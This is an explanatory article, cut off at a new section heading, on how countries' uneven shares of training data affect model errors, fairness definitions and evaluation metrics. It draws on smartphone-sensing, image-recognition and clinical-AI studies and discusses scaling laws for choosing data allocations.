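# Uneven national representation in training data: effects on fairness, rare classes and the choice of metric

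## What does it mean for a few countries to dominate a training set?

A machine-learning model learns patterns from a training set, a collection of examples labeled with the right answers, and applies those patterns to new cases. When one model has to serve several countries, the examples often come overwhelmingly from one or two of them. The model may then work well on average but badly in the countries that supplied little data, a failure the average doesn't show. Researchers study this problem under names such as representation bias, subpopulation shift and group fairness. The obvious fix is to even out the data, but that has drawbacks too.

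*Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (Assi, Kun and colleagues, 2023) shows the size of the problem in a dataset from students' phones. The study followed 637 students at five universities for four weeks in November 2020. A phone app asked them every hour what they were doing and logged more than thirty sensors in the background, from step counts and WiFi signals to the time spent in each type of app. The model has to use the twenty minutes of phone data around a report to infer which of twelve activities (sleeping, studying, eating, shopping and so on) the student had chosen.

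| Country | University | Students | Reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | University of Trento | 259 | 116,170 | 53.7% |
| Mongolia | National University of Mongolia | 224 | 65,387 | 30.2% |
| UK | London School of Economics | 86 | 20,238 | 9.4% |
| Denmark | Aalborg University | 26 | 7,461 | 3.5% |
| Paraguay | Universidad Católica, Asunción | 42 | 6,998 | 3.2% |
| All | | 637 | 216,254 | 100% |

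Italy and Mongolia together supply 84% of the reports, while Paraguay supplies 3%. A country's fraction of the training set is its allocation, which depends on whether one counts reports or students. Italy has about 17 times as many reports as Paraguay but only six times as many students, because the average student in Trento filed about 450 reports and the average student in Asunción filed fewer than 170. Reports from one person tend to resemble each other, so the 7,461 Danish reports, which come from only 26 students, may be less useful than their number suggests for a model meant to work on new people.

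### Country, site and class imbalance

Country imbalance means that countries contribute very different numbers of examples to a training set. Site imbalance means that the places where data is collected, such as hospitals or universities, contribute very different numbers, whether they are in one country or several. The two coincide in the phone data because each country has only one university. The Danish participants are students at Aalborg with a mean age of 30, while the students in Mongolia have a mean age of 22. If the model makes more errors in one of these countries than in the other, the cause could be the country, the university, the students' ages or their phones.

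Class imbalance means that some labels are much more frequent than others, and the infrequent ones are the rare classes. The students picked from a list of 34 activities, and their choices were very uneven, partly because pandemic restrictions kept them from travelling and shopping. Assi and colleagues reduced the list to twelve by merging similar activities and dropping others. They dropped some, such as listening to music, because not every country had enough data on them, so a shortage in a small country can remove a class for all the others.

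Country and class imbalance also cross. Mäder, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez (2024), in *Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data*, used the same data collection for a simpler question, whether a student was alone or not. They count 292,074 reports, more than the activity study, so the rows below do not match the ones above. Multiplying each country's reports by its share of "alone" answers gives roughly these numbers:

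| Country | Alone | Not alone | Share alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 98,000 | 53,300 | 65% |
| Mongolia | 23,100 | 71,100 | 25% |
| UK | 18,400 | 8,300 | 69% |
| Denmark | 5,000 | 5,100 | 50% |
| Paraguay | 5,300 | 4,400 | 55% |
| All | 149,900 | 142,200 | 51% |

The classes are almost perfectly balanced overall, but not within most of the countries. Italy supplies about 65% of all "alone" reports, and Mongolia supplies half of all "not alone" reports. Any phone data that reveals the country therefore also helps predict the class. A model can use this to predict "alone" for phones that look Italian and "not alone" for phones that look Mongolian. Mongolian students who are alone then become hard to classify, even though neither Mongolia nor the "alone" class is scarce in the data.

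A dataset can contain very few examples of a rare class from a small group. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied automated scoring of school science tests in California. Of the answers from pupils still learning English, 3.76% were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all answers.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put these cases into one formula. They split an input *x* into core features, which bear on the label wherever the example comes from, and attributes *a*, which could be the country or the site. By Bayes' theorem the probability of a label *y* is then a product of three factors:

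P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

Class imbalance skews P(y), which pushes predictions towards frequent labels. The pairing of Italy with "alone" affects the middle factor. Yang and colleagues call such a pairing a spurious correlation when it holds in the training data but fails in use. They treat an attribute absent from training, such as a new country, as a separate case, and note that real datasets often combine several of these problems.

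They also place plain under-representation of an attribute in the middle factor, but that factor equals one if the country adds no information about the label beyond the core features, however few examples the country has. A small share alone would therefore not change an ideal prediction. It does harm because real models estimate from finite data and have to fit every country with one set of parameters.

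### Why ordinary training favours the large countries

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model's parameters to make the average error over all training examples as small as possible. Nothing in that average mentions countries, but one can regroup it by country. If country *c* supplies n_c of the n examples, and R_c is the model's average error on them, the total is

R = Σ (n_c / n) × R_c

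Wang and colleagues derive this sum for two groups of pupils and show that the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, splits up in the same way. For the phone data, before any examples go aside for testing, it reads

R = 0.537 R(Italy) + 0.302 R(Mongolia) + 0.094 R(UK) + 0.035 R(Denmark) + 0.032 R(Paraguay)

Suppose Italy has more than sixteen times as many training examples as Paraguay, and an adjustment to the model lowers the Italian error rate by one percentage point, raises the Paraguayan rate by sixteen, and changes nothing elsewhere. The total error still falls, so training moves the model in that direction. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for this result, in which the average error is low but the error is high for some group with a small share of the data.

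How much this imbalance harms the smaller countries also depends on whether the same clues point to the same activity everywhere. Where they do, Italian examples also help the model predict activities in Paraguay. Walking is one such activity in the phone data, since steps and movement on foot were among the best clues in all five countries. The clues for "watching something" varied more. Time in entertainment apps was among the top three in Italy, Denmark and the UK, but not in Mongolia or Paraguay. For an activity like this, a single set of parameters has to be a compromise between countries, and the weights in the sum above determine how much it favors each one.

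### Ways to train and test

A pooled model is trained and tested on data from all the countries. The phone studies call it "multi-country", and it is the default when nobody tracks which country the data came from. A country-specific model is trained and tested on data from a single country, so a Paraguayan model can use at most 6,998 reports. Switching from a country-specific model to a pooled one both increases the amount of training data and reduces the share of it that resembles data from the country in question.

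An unseen-country test evaluates a model on data from a country that supplied no training data. The term for this in the phone studies is "country-agnostic". Assi and colleagues ran two versions. In one, they trained on a single country and tested on another, for example training on Italy and testing on Mongolia, which imitates exporting a finished product. In the other, they trained on four countries and tested on the fifth.

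It also matters whether the training data includes the people in the test. A population-level model is trained on about 70% of the participants and tested on the others. A hybrid model's training data includes some of the test participants' data, in the activity study about 70% of their reports, and the test uses the rest. Mäder and colleagues also split the reports by time, moving only the earlier half of each test person's reports into training, so that the model was never trained on a person's later reports. A population-level score estimates how well an app would work for a new user, and a hybrid score estimates how well it would work for someone who has used it for a while. Hybrid scores are usually higher.

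In the activity study, a hybrid model for Mongolia trains on Italian data plus 70% of the data from the Mongolian students in the test, so Mongolia is no longer strictly unseen. Mäder and colleagues used only population-level models to test unseen countries, so their study gives cleaner evidence about countries absent from the training data.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Take 100 reports, of which 10 are shopping. A model labels 8 reports as shopping and is right about 6 of them.

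Prevalence is the fraction of cases that belong to the class of interest, here 10%. It is a property of the population, not the model, and it can differ between countries. The prevalence of "alone" is 25% in the Mongolian data and 69% in the British data. Precision is the fraction of the model's positive labels that are right, here 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, is the fraction of true cases that the model finds, here 6 of 10, or 0.60.

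F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The harmonic mean of two numbers stays close to the smaller one, so F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, as Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*. Precision, recall and F1 all depend on a decision threshold. The model produces a probability for each report, and somebody has to choose the value above which a report counts as shopping.

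AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains it through pairs. Matching each of the 10 shopping reports with each of the 90 others makes 900 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the shopping report has the higher probability. If that happens in 810 pairs, the AUROC is 0.90. A model that can't tell the classes apart gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

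Assi and colleagues compute each score separately for the twelve activities, then average the results, giving frequent activities more weight. Their description of AUROC as something like an average of F1 scores over different thresholds is misleading, because AUROC does not use precision and can differ from F1 when an activity is rare.

### Two meanings of fairness between countries

Fairness between countries can mean that the model should be about as good in Paraguay as in Italy, with unfairness measured by the size of the gap. It can also mean choosing, from all the models one could build, the one that performs best in its worst-served country. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, trace the two meanings to different principles of justice, the first to egalitarianism and the second to the max-min principle of the political philosopher John Rawls.

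Minimizing the higher of the two countries' error rates and minimizing the gap between them often select the same model. This happens if every improvement for Paraguay makes the model worse for Italy until their error rates are equal. The two goals select different models when Paraguay's error rate stops improving before that point. Suppose a model errs on 20% of Italian reports and 35% of Paraguayan ones, and no available model gets Paraguay below 30%. A model with error rates of 22% for Italy and 30% for Paraguay does as well as possible for Paraguay but leaves a gap of eight percentage points. Closing the gap requires both countries to have the same error rate, at 30% or higher. Deliberately making the model worse on Italian reports would achieve this without helping any student in Paraguay.

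Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its operators can flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. At some point, flagging more patients would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The operators can still close it by flagging fewer white patients, so that the system misses more of their cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such outcomes follow naturally when developers demand equality first and then pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. They still value equality measures as a warning that a system may be harming groups in different ways.

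*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument that the problem is general. Suppose a model has the same error, *g*, in every country. The model with the smallest possible worst-country error cannot have a worst error above *g*, because the equal-error model was one of the candidates. Its error is therefore at most *g* in every country, and wherever it is lower, the equal-error model does worse in that country without doing better in any other. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) adds that, unless the lowest achievable error happens to be identical for all groups, equalizing errors may require making some group worse off with no benefit to any other. It also points out a weakness of minimizing the worst group's error, which is that with more than two groups, many models can share the same worst error but differ greatly in their errors on the remaining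 groups.

The best attainable score may be lower in some countries because their activities are harder to predict. Always predicting the most common activity gives an F1 of 0.26 in Mongolia and 0.17 in Italy, so the same score would be a smaller improvement over that baseline in Mongolia. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proposes measuring the fraction of the possible gain over such a baseline that a model achieves for each group. The paper tests this on predictions of income from age in North Dakota, where the possible gain was about ten times as large for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest absolute shortfall from each group's own best model gave white workers worse predictions than the baseline, while maximising the smallest fraction gave both groups 57% of their possible gain.

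The calculation requires knowing the best model for each group. For Italy, a country-specific model trained on a large part of the country's 116,170 reports is a reasonable stand-in. Paraguay has only 6,998 reports, so a country-specific model probably understates what a model could achieve there, and a pooled model that matches it may still serve Paraguayan students badly.

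## How unevenly do large datasets represent countries, and does accuracy follow?

In the phone study, the researchers knew the country of every report because they had recruited the students themselves. Large image and text datasets mostly come from the web, usually with no record of country. To measure how evenly these datasets represent countries, researchers have to infer the country from captions, photo coordinates or the headquarters of the organization that released the data, each of which measures something slightly different.

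### Images and captions

*Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used captions to measure how often countries appear in three English-language datasets that developers commonly train image models on. The team collected captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads, kitchens and flags. A language model identified the place names and selected a country for each from candidates in a geographical database, since "Cambridge" may be in England or Massachusetts. On 5,000 captions that the team had labeled by hand, this method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93. Of the captions that named a place, 48% named one in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American ones for 1.8%.

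Countries with larger economies appear in more captions, with a correlation of about 0.82 between a country's GDP and its number of captions. In Re-LAION, one of the three datasets, the correlation is only 0.22 with GDP per person and 0.26 with population, so the total size of a country's economy seems to matter more than how rich its people are. South America's share also depends on language, rising from 1.8% in the English captions to 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish ones, so a developer who keeps only English captions creates part of the imbalance.

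More than half of the captions name no place, and for kitchens and living rooms the figure is above 80%. The shares above cover only the captions that do. If Americans writing for other Americans rarely mention the country, the true American share is higher still. More images also don't always mean more variety. Re-LAION has more images of Norway than of Mexico, but the Norwegian ones mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the Mexican ones cover a wider range of subjects.

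Coordinates show where a photo was taken even when its caption doesn't. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) describes 4.2 million photos with coordinates from YFCC100M, a collection of freely licensed photos from Flickr. The G7 countries (the US, Canada, the UK, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) supply more than 57% of them, and adding the rest of Europe brings the share to 78%. Asia supplies 12.1%, South America 4.2% and Africa 1.6%, and only 12 African countries have more than a thousand photos each. Representation is also very uneven within continents. Chile has 4.5% of South America's people but 17% of the continent's photos.

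Locatelli and colleagues tried to even out their sample by limiting the number of photos from any one area. Africa's share rose only to 3.7%, and the G7 still supplied 44%.

### Measuring inequality with the Gini coefficient

Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. They recorded where each organization that created a dataset has its headquarters, and summarized the result with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If *n* countries supply amounts x₁ to xₙ with a mean of x̄, the coefficient compares every pair of countries:

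G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all countries supply the same amount of data, and it approaches 1 when a single country out of many supplies everything. It is 0.51 for the reports in the five-country activity study. Adding 190 other countries that supplied no reports raises it to 0.99, although the data have not changed. Coefficients from two studies are therefore comparable only if both count the same list of countries.

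The audit gives coefficients of 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. North American and European organizations created datasets holding 93% of the text and about 60% of the hours of speech and video. African and South American organizations account for less than 0.2% of all three. The number of countries with at least one dataset has risen steadily since 2013, but the coefficients have not changed significantly, because the established countries also kept adding data.

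These figures describe who makes datasets, which can differ from where the data come from. An American university can release recordings from Kenya, and a German company's dataset may consist of YouTube videos from around the world.

### Clinical data

Medical data show a different pattern, with China often the largest source or close to it. The most recent broad review, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026), covers 171 studies, published up to January 2024, of AI systems already in clinical use. It counts the patients on whom doctors used or tested these systems, not those in the training data.

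Other reviews cover material closer to the training data. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* covers 390 clinical AI studies, and *State of abdominal CT datasets* covers public collections of scans. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the datasets used in validation studies of commercial software that analyzes eye images. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* reviews models that predict deaths around birth.

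| Review | What it counts | Largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Studies of systems in use, by patients' country | China 29%, US 19%, UK 7%, South Korea 6% |
| *Gender and racial bias unveiled* | Published models | China, Taiwan and Hong Kong 32%, EU 22%, US 18% |
| *State of abdominal CT datasets* | Public scan datasets | US 21%, China 9%, France 9% |
| *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* | Validation datasets for eye images | US 20%, China 14%, UK 8%, India 8% |
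| *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* | Datasets for predicting deaths around birth | Asia 46%, Africa 15%, Europe 13%, North America 13% |

The newborn studies are an exception, because nearly 70% of the publications came from Europe and North America but most of the data came from elsewhere. Counting authors by region would have misrepresented where the data came from. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites an older and larger count, a 2022 review of 7,314 clinical AI studies, in which 41% of the datasets came from the US.

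Poor countries are scarce in most of these counts. In the review by Chen and colleagues, 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries and none came from a low-income country. The review reports a Gini coefficient of 0.97. That figure must include the many countries with no patients, because the studies came from only 33 countries and no country had more than 29% of them. In the eye-image review, a quarter of the datasets (48) came from low- and middle-income countries, but 42 of those came from China and India.

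Data can be just as unbalanced within one country. Stanford HAI's *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020) summarizes more than 70 studies that trained diagnostic algorithms on American patients. Their data came overwhelmingly from California, Massachusetts and New York, with little or nothing from the other 47 states.

Chen and colleagues also found that the AI systems were right in 82.9% of cases within the country or city where developers had built them, and in 74.1% elsewhere. Human practitioners scored about 77% and 76% on the same two sets of cases. These results are consistent with AI systems being less accurate elsewhere, but the two AI figures come from different studies, which may also differ in diseases and methods.

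### Recognizing objects around the world

The most direct comparisons of accuracy across countries use photographs. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) began this work in *No Classification without Representation* with two image datasets, ImageNet and Open Images. Among the images whose country they could identify, the US supplied about 45% of ImageNet and 32% of Open Images. China supplied only about 1% of each dataset and India about 2%, though they are the two most populous countries.

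The team then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online photos from their own communities that matched certain labels. A classifier trained on ImageNet often mistook the bridegrooms in these photos for chain mail, a kind of armor. A second classifier, trained on Open Images, was more confident about bridegrooms from the US and Australia than about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. The test relied on web search and automatic filters, which use image classifiers, so it may have missed the most unfamiliar photos.

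DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, avoided this by using Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items from homes at very different income levels. They tested five commercial systems and one public model, and counted an answer correct if any of the top five guesses matched the label. Accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the US than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. It was also about 10% lower in homes with incomes below $50 a month than in those with incomes above $3,500.

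In *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether better models close such gaps. They compared 98 models, from small older networks to versions of CLIP, which is trained on pairs of images and captions. For each percentage point gained on ImageNet, the models gained 1.44 points on harder variants of it, which contain sketches or objects in odd positions, but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street.

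The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street grew from 5.4 points among the weakest models to 19.1 among the strongest. Accuracy rose in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe. The newer models are therefore fairer if fairness means better accuracy for Africa, the worst-served region, but less fair if it means similar accuracy across regions.

The widening gap did not appear on GeoDE, a second set of photos from six world regions. The gap there was only 5.0 points on average for the older ResNet models and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and progress on ImageNet did not predict a smaller gap. There is therefore more evidence that progress has failed to close the gap than that it has widened it. Larger models and larger training sets did not narrow the gap, though the error bars were too wide to establish a trend.

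Accuracy still varies with income in newer models. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP and the more recent SigLIP 2 on retrieving Dollar Street photos that match an object's name. Both models found a larger share of the matching photos when the photos came from richer homes.

Tests of general-purpose chatbots have measured a different skill, guessing where a photo was taken. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost always right in North America, Russia and Australia, but accuracy fell sharply in some other countries. *Where on Earth?* (2025) found scores up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. A model that scores low in a country may still recognize a stove there, and some places offer fewer visible clues to their location.

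Locatelli and colleagues show how hard it is to link such errors to a region's share of the data. They fitted a simple formula that predicts a landmark photo's coordinates from a model's internal activity, using a sample that was about two-thirds European. With Google's Gemma 3, the median errors were:

| Continent | Share of photos | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 67% | 753 km |
| Asia | 15% | 1,546 km |
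| North America | 11% | 1,768 km |
| South America | 2.5% | 3,965 km |
| Africa | 1.1% | 1,866 km |
| Oceania | 1.0% | 7,259 km |

Europe does best, as its share would suggest. But Africa's share and error are both less than half of South America's. A likely reason is that a formula fitted mostly to European photos shifts predictions towards Europe, which adds fewer kilometers of error for a photo from Egypt than for one from Peru. If so, some of the error comes from the formula rather than from what the model learned about each continent.

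### Why accuracy differs between countries

A lower score in one country can come from scarce training data, but also from poorer households, different-looking objects, worse photos or labels that don't fit. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards et al., 2023) is the most systematic attempt to separate these causes. On Dollar Street, CLIP's accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income homes.

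Image resolution explains almost none of this, since its correlation with accuracy was below 0.05. But resolution is only one part of image quality, and dark photos were more common among the models' mistakes.

To measure how objects differ, annotators compared about 14,000 photos with three typical photos of the same kind of object and marked what set each one apart, such as its pose, color or texture. They marked texture in 10.2% of photos from low-income homes and in 2.0% from high-income homes. The team then calculated an error ratio for each feature:

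error ratio = [P(feature | error) − P(feature)] / P(feature)

If 5% of all photos have an unusual texture but 15% of the misclassified ones do, the ratio is (15 − 5) / 5 = 2. The gaps were most closely tied to texture, darker lighting and occlusion (something blocking part of the object). Classes whose photos differed most between income levels lost about three times as much accuracy as those whose photos differed least.

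This evidence is partly circular. The typical photos were the ones that an existing model had classified correctly with the most confidence, so annotators were partly marking how much a photo differed from images that models already handle well. Better evidence that texture matters comes from training a model to rely on it less, which raised accuracy by 0.8% overall and by 4.1% on low-income photos with unusual textures. This improvement is small compared with the whole gap.

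Labels are another source of error. DeVries and colleagues noticed that a Dollar Street photo labeled "refrigerator" may show pots that a family uses to keep food cool. A model that answers "pot" correctly identifies the object but is marked wrong. Nwatu and colleagues used AI models to name the object in each photo and found that the name didn't match the label for an average of 38% of photos per topic.

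Gustafson and colleagues had people in six countries review 2,476 photos with disputed labels. Reviewers from the photo's own region rejected the label 49% of the time, compared with 47% for reviewers from elsewhere, so people in different regions seem to understand the words in much the same way. Bad labels could still be more common in photos of poor homes, where a straw mat may be labeled "bed".

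When Nwatu and colleagues replaced object names such as "bed" with descriptions of function such as "object that provides a place to sleep", the median performance gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by 6 percentage points for CLIP and by 11 for SigLIP 2. But CLIP found fewer of the right photos overall, so its gap shrank partly because results for richer homes got worse. Combining the name with the function worked better, clearly improving results for poorer homes and only slightly worsening them for richer ones.

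Descriptions can't help if a dataset has no category for an object. ImageNet has classes for 8 of 100 less common household items, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and 34 of the 100 are missing from all seven datasets that the team checked.

Household income explains part of the apparent difference in accuracy between countries. DeVries and colleagues found that accuracy rises with income even within India. Dollar Street includes very poor homes, so its accuracy gap between Europe and Africa also reflects a gap between rich and poor. This may be one reason the gap on GeoDE is only about a third as large, although GeoDE also covers different objects.

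The role of scarce data is harder to determine. Gustafson and colleagues found only a weak correlation, below 0.25, between the number of ImageNet photos of a class and accuracy on that class. But this result concerns imbalance between classes, not between countries. A dataset can have thousands of photos of stoves and hardly any of the charcoal stoves people use in Togo.

Richards and colleagues came closer by retraining only the last layer of a model on part of Dollar Street. That layer turns the features the model has already learned into labels.

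| Test photos | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Regional gap before | Regional gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Part of the jump on Dollar Street probably comes from learning that dataset's own labels. The improvement on GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, suggests that more representative photos also help in general. The retraining left the model's earlier layers unchanged, so they must already have contained much of the information needed to tell these objects apart. But the new photos added more countries, poorer homes and unfamiliar objects at the same time. Isolating the effect of scarcity would require an experiment that varies a country's share of the data and keeps everything else fixed.

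## How does a country's share of the training data affect errors there?

A country with a small share of the training data can have a high error rate for several reasons. It may have too few examples to learn from, or the model may rely on patterns that hold only in countries with more data. The correct label for the same input may differ between countries, and some labels may be common in one country and rare in another. More local data helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

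Researchers have tested the effect of a group's share of the training data by training the same model on many mixtures. Most of these experiments divide the data by age, sex or type of image, so their evidence about countries is indirect.

### Too few local examples

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error for a group into three parts:

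error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, for example because studying and watching a film leave the same traces on a phone. Bias is the error that arises when a model can't fit the group's patterns however much data it gets. Variance is the error that comes from which reports happened to be collected. If researchers collected a different set of 7,000 reports in Paraguay, a model trained on them would make somewhat different predictions, and with fewer reports the differences would be larger.

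Having few training examples from a country raises error there mainly by increasing variance, so collecting more local examples helps. Reducing noise requires a different remedy, such as an extra sensor. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if noise is higher in Paraguay than in Italy, a model can have equal expected error in both countries only if it gets new information or predicts worse than it could.

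The 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* points out that there is by definition less data about a minority, so models of it tend to be worse. Better methods can't easily close the gap, because a technique that learns more from few examples would improve results for the majority too.

### One feature with opposite meanings

The same essay describes a social network that tries to detect fake user names. Among white Americans an unusual name is a sign of a fake profile, while in some other ethnic groups real names are often unique. Some invented numbers show what happens when a model learns from both kinds of users at once. Suppose country A supplies 900 profiles and country B supplies 100:

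| | Country A | Country B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual names | 450, of which 360 fake | 50, of which 10 fake | 500, of which 370 fake |
| Common names | 450, of which 90 fake | 50, of which 40 fake | 500, of which 130 fake |

In the combined data, 74% of unusual names are fake, so a model that uses only this feature labels unusual names fake and common names real. It misclassifies 20% of profiles in A and 80% in B, or 26% overall. The opposite rule would misclassify 74% overall.

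Country B's high error comes from its small share of the pooled data, not from the size of its sample. A hundred profiles are enough to show that unusual names in B are usually real, and a model trained on B alone would be wrong only 20% of the time. Collecting ten times as much data from both countries would not change the pooled rule. B's error stays at 80% until B supplies more than half of the data, then drops to 20% while A's rises to 80%. Real models use many features and rarely switch so abruptly, but they also shift toward the patterns of the country with more data.

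A model that also receives the country as an input can learn a separate rule for each country. However, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) found in *Representation Matters* that including the group among the inputs could make errors rise more steeply for groups with a small share of the training data, probably because the model had to learn group-specific patterns from very few examples.

The relationship between inputs and labels often differs from place to place because the data omit a relevant variable. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts employment, trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland. The training data do not include education, which affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. People with identical records can therefore have different chances of being employed in each state. The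 model did worse in Maryland, and more data from West Virginia would not have shown this difference.

### Labels that are common in one country and rare in another

*Multimodal Knowledge Aggregation for Microbial Keratitis* (Wang, Woodward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to tell bacterial from fungal eye infections using photographs and patient records. In India, 82% of the 1,172 patients had fungal infections, while in the US, 82% of the 473 patients had bacterial ones.

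Fungal infections make up 64% of the combined data, so a model that couldn't tell which country a photo came from would tend to guess "fungal" whenever the photo was ambiguous. It would be applying the larger country's label frequencies to the smaller one, and the guess would be wrong for most American patients.

The model in this study seems to have recognized the country, and it often missed whichever type of infection was rare there. It found only 30% of the fungal infections in the US and 39% of the bacterial infections in India. This pattern persisted when the researchers removed the country from the inputs, and also when they used only the photos. A rule that ignores the eye and labels every Indian patient fungal and every American patient bacterial is right 81.9% of the time, compared with 84.5% for the full model.

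Although India supplied 71% of the patients, the model usually missed one type of infection there. Training a separate model for each country did not solve the problem, so pooling the countries' data cannot be the only cause.

### A formula for error and sample size

Statisticians call expected error "risk". The risk for a whole population is an average of the risks in its groups, weighted by their size:

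R = Σ γ_g × R_g

Here γ_g is group *g*'s share of the people who will use the model, and R_g is the error in that group. The earlier sum for ordinary training has the same form but uses the allocations α_g as weights. In the example with names, the population error is 26% if country B has a tenth of the users and 50% if it has half. A developer usually can't choose γ_g but can often influence α_g.

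Rolf and colleagues propose a scaling law, a formula for how a group's error changes with the amount of data:

R_g ≈ σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_g | Number of training examples from group *g*, equal to α_g × n |
| n | Number of training examples from all groups together |
| σ_g | How strongly the error depends on the group's own examples |
| τ_g | How strongly the error depends on the total number of examples |
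| p, q | How quickly the error falls as n_g and n grow |
| δ_g | The floor, which no amount of data removes |

Doubling a country's own examples halves the local part of its error when p = 1, but reduces that part by only 13% when p = 0.2.

A country's error can depend on both the total number of training examples, n, and the number from that country, n_g. Suppose two countries share the same relationship between inputs and outcome, except that outcomes in one are higher by a constant amount. Examples from either country help to estimate the shared relationship, so the error in that estimate shrinks as n grows. Only local examples help to estimate the country's own constant, so the error in the constant shrinks as n_g grows. The law of Chen, Johansson and Sontag was similar, but it included only a term for n_g and a minimum error, with no term for n.

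The law applies only above some minimum number of local examples, so it can't predict the error in a country that supplied none. It also doesn't account for the example with names, where B's error depended on its share of the data and not on its number of profiles.

### The best allocation under the law

Under this law, one more example from group *g* lowers the population error by roughly γ_g × σ_g² × p / n_g^(p+1). If this gain were larger for Paraguay than for Italy, replacing an Italian example with a Paraguayan one would reduce the error further. At the best allocation the gains are therefore equal, which gives

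α_g* = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ_h (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

If two countries have 90% and 10% of the users, equal values of σ, and p = 1, the smaller country should supply 25% of the training data, since the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in a 3:1 ratio. This split is best even for a developer who cares only about the average user, because the hundredth example from a country reduces error more than the ten-thousandth. If σ² is four times as large in the smaller country, its best share rises to 40%.

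The formula favors small groups, but the shares it gives are generally not equal. It applies to comparisons between training sets of the same total size, n. Discarding data from a large country would reduce n, so the formula alone does not justify doing so.

### How well the law fitted

Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to five datasets, each with two groups, by training models on many combinations of n_g and n. They let the exponents differ between groups.

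| Data | Groups | Estimated p | Which sample size mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of animals and vehicles | Animals, vehicles | 0.47, 0.54 | The group's own |
| Photos of skin lesions | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 0.20, 0.13 | The group's own for older patients; both for younger |
| Book reviews | History, fantasy | 0.07, 0.02 | The total |
| Online course records | Less educated, more educated | 0.14, 0.07 | The total |
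| Census records | Women, men | 0.02, 0.21 | The total |

The fitted curves followed the main trends, but different parameter values could fit the same data about equally well. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single estimate. The exponents also differ between groups, but the formula for the best allocation assumes they are the same.

The experiments showed more robustly that extreme allocations raise the average error. In the photos of animals and vehicles, it rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. In the skin photos, it rose when older patients made up less than 20%. Between these extremes, the average error hardly changed, though the errors for individual groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often reduce errors for a badly served group without raising the average error much.

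The team also used the law to plan data collection. They fitted it to 2,500 book reviews from each genre, then chose the mixture with the lowest predicted error for the worse-served genre. On average, this mixture gave that genre a lower error than equal shares or population shares did, without raising the average error. But over ten repetitions, the recommended share of one genre in a new training set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

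### When other groups' data do harm

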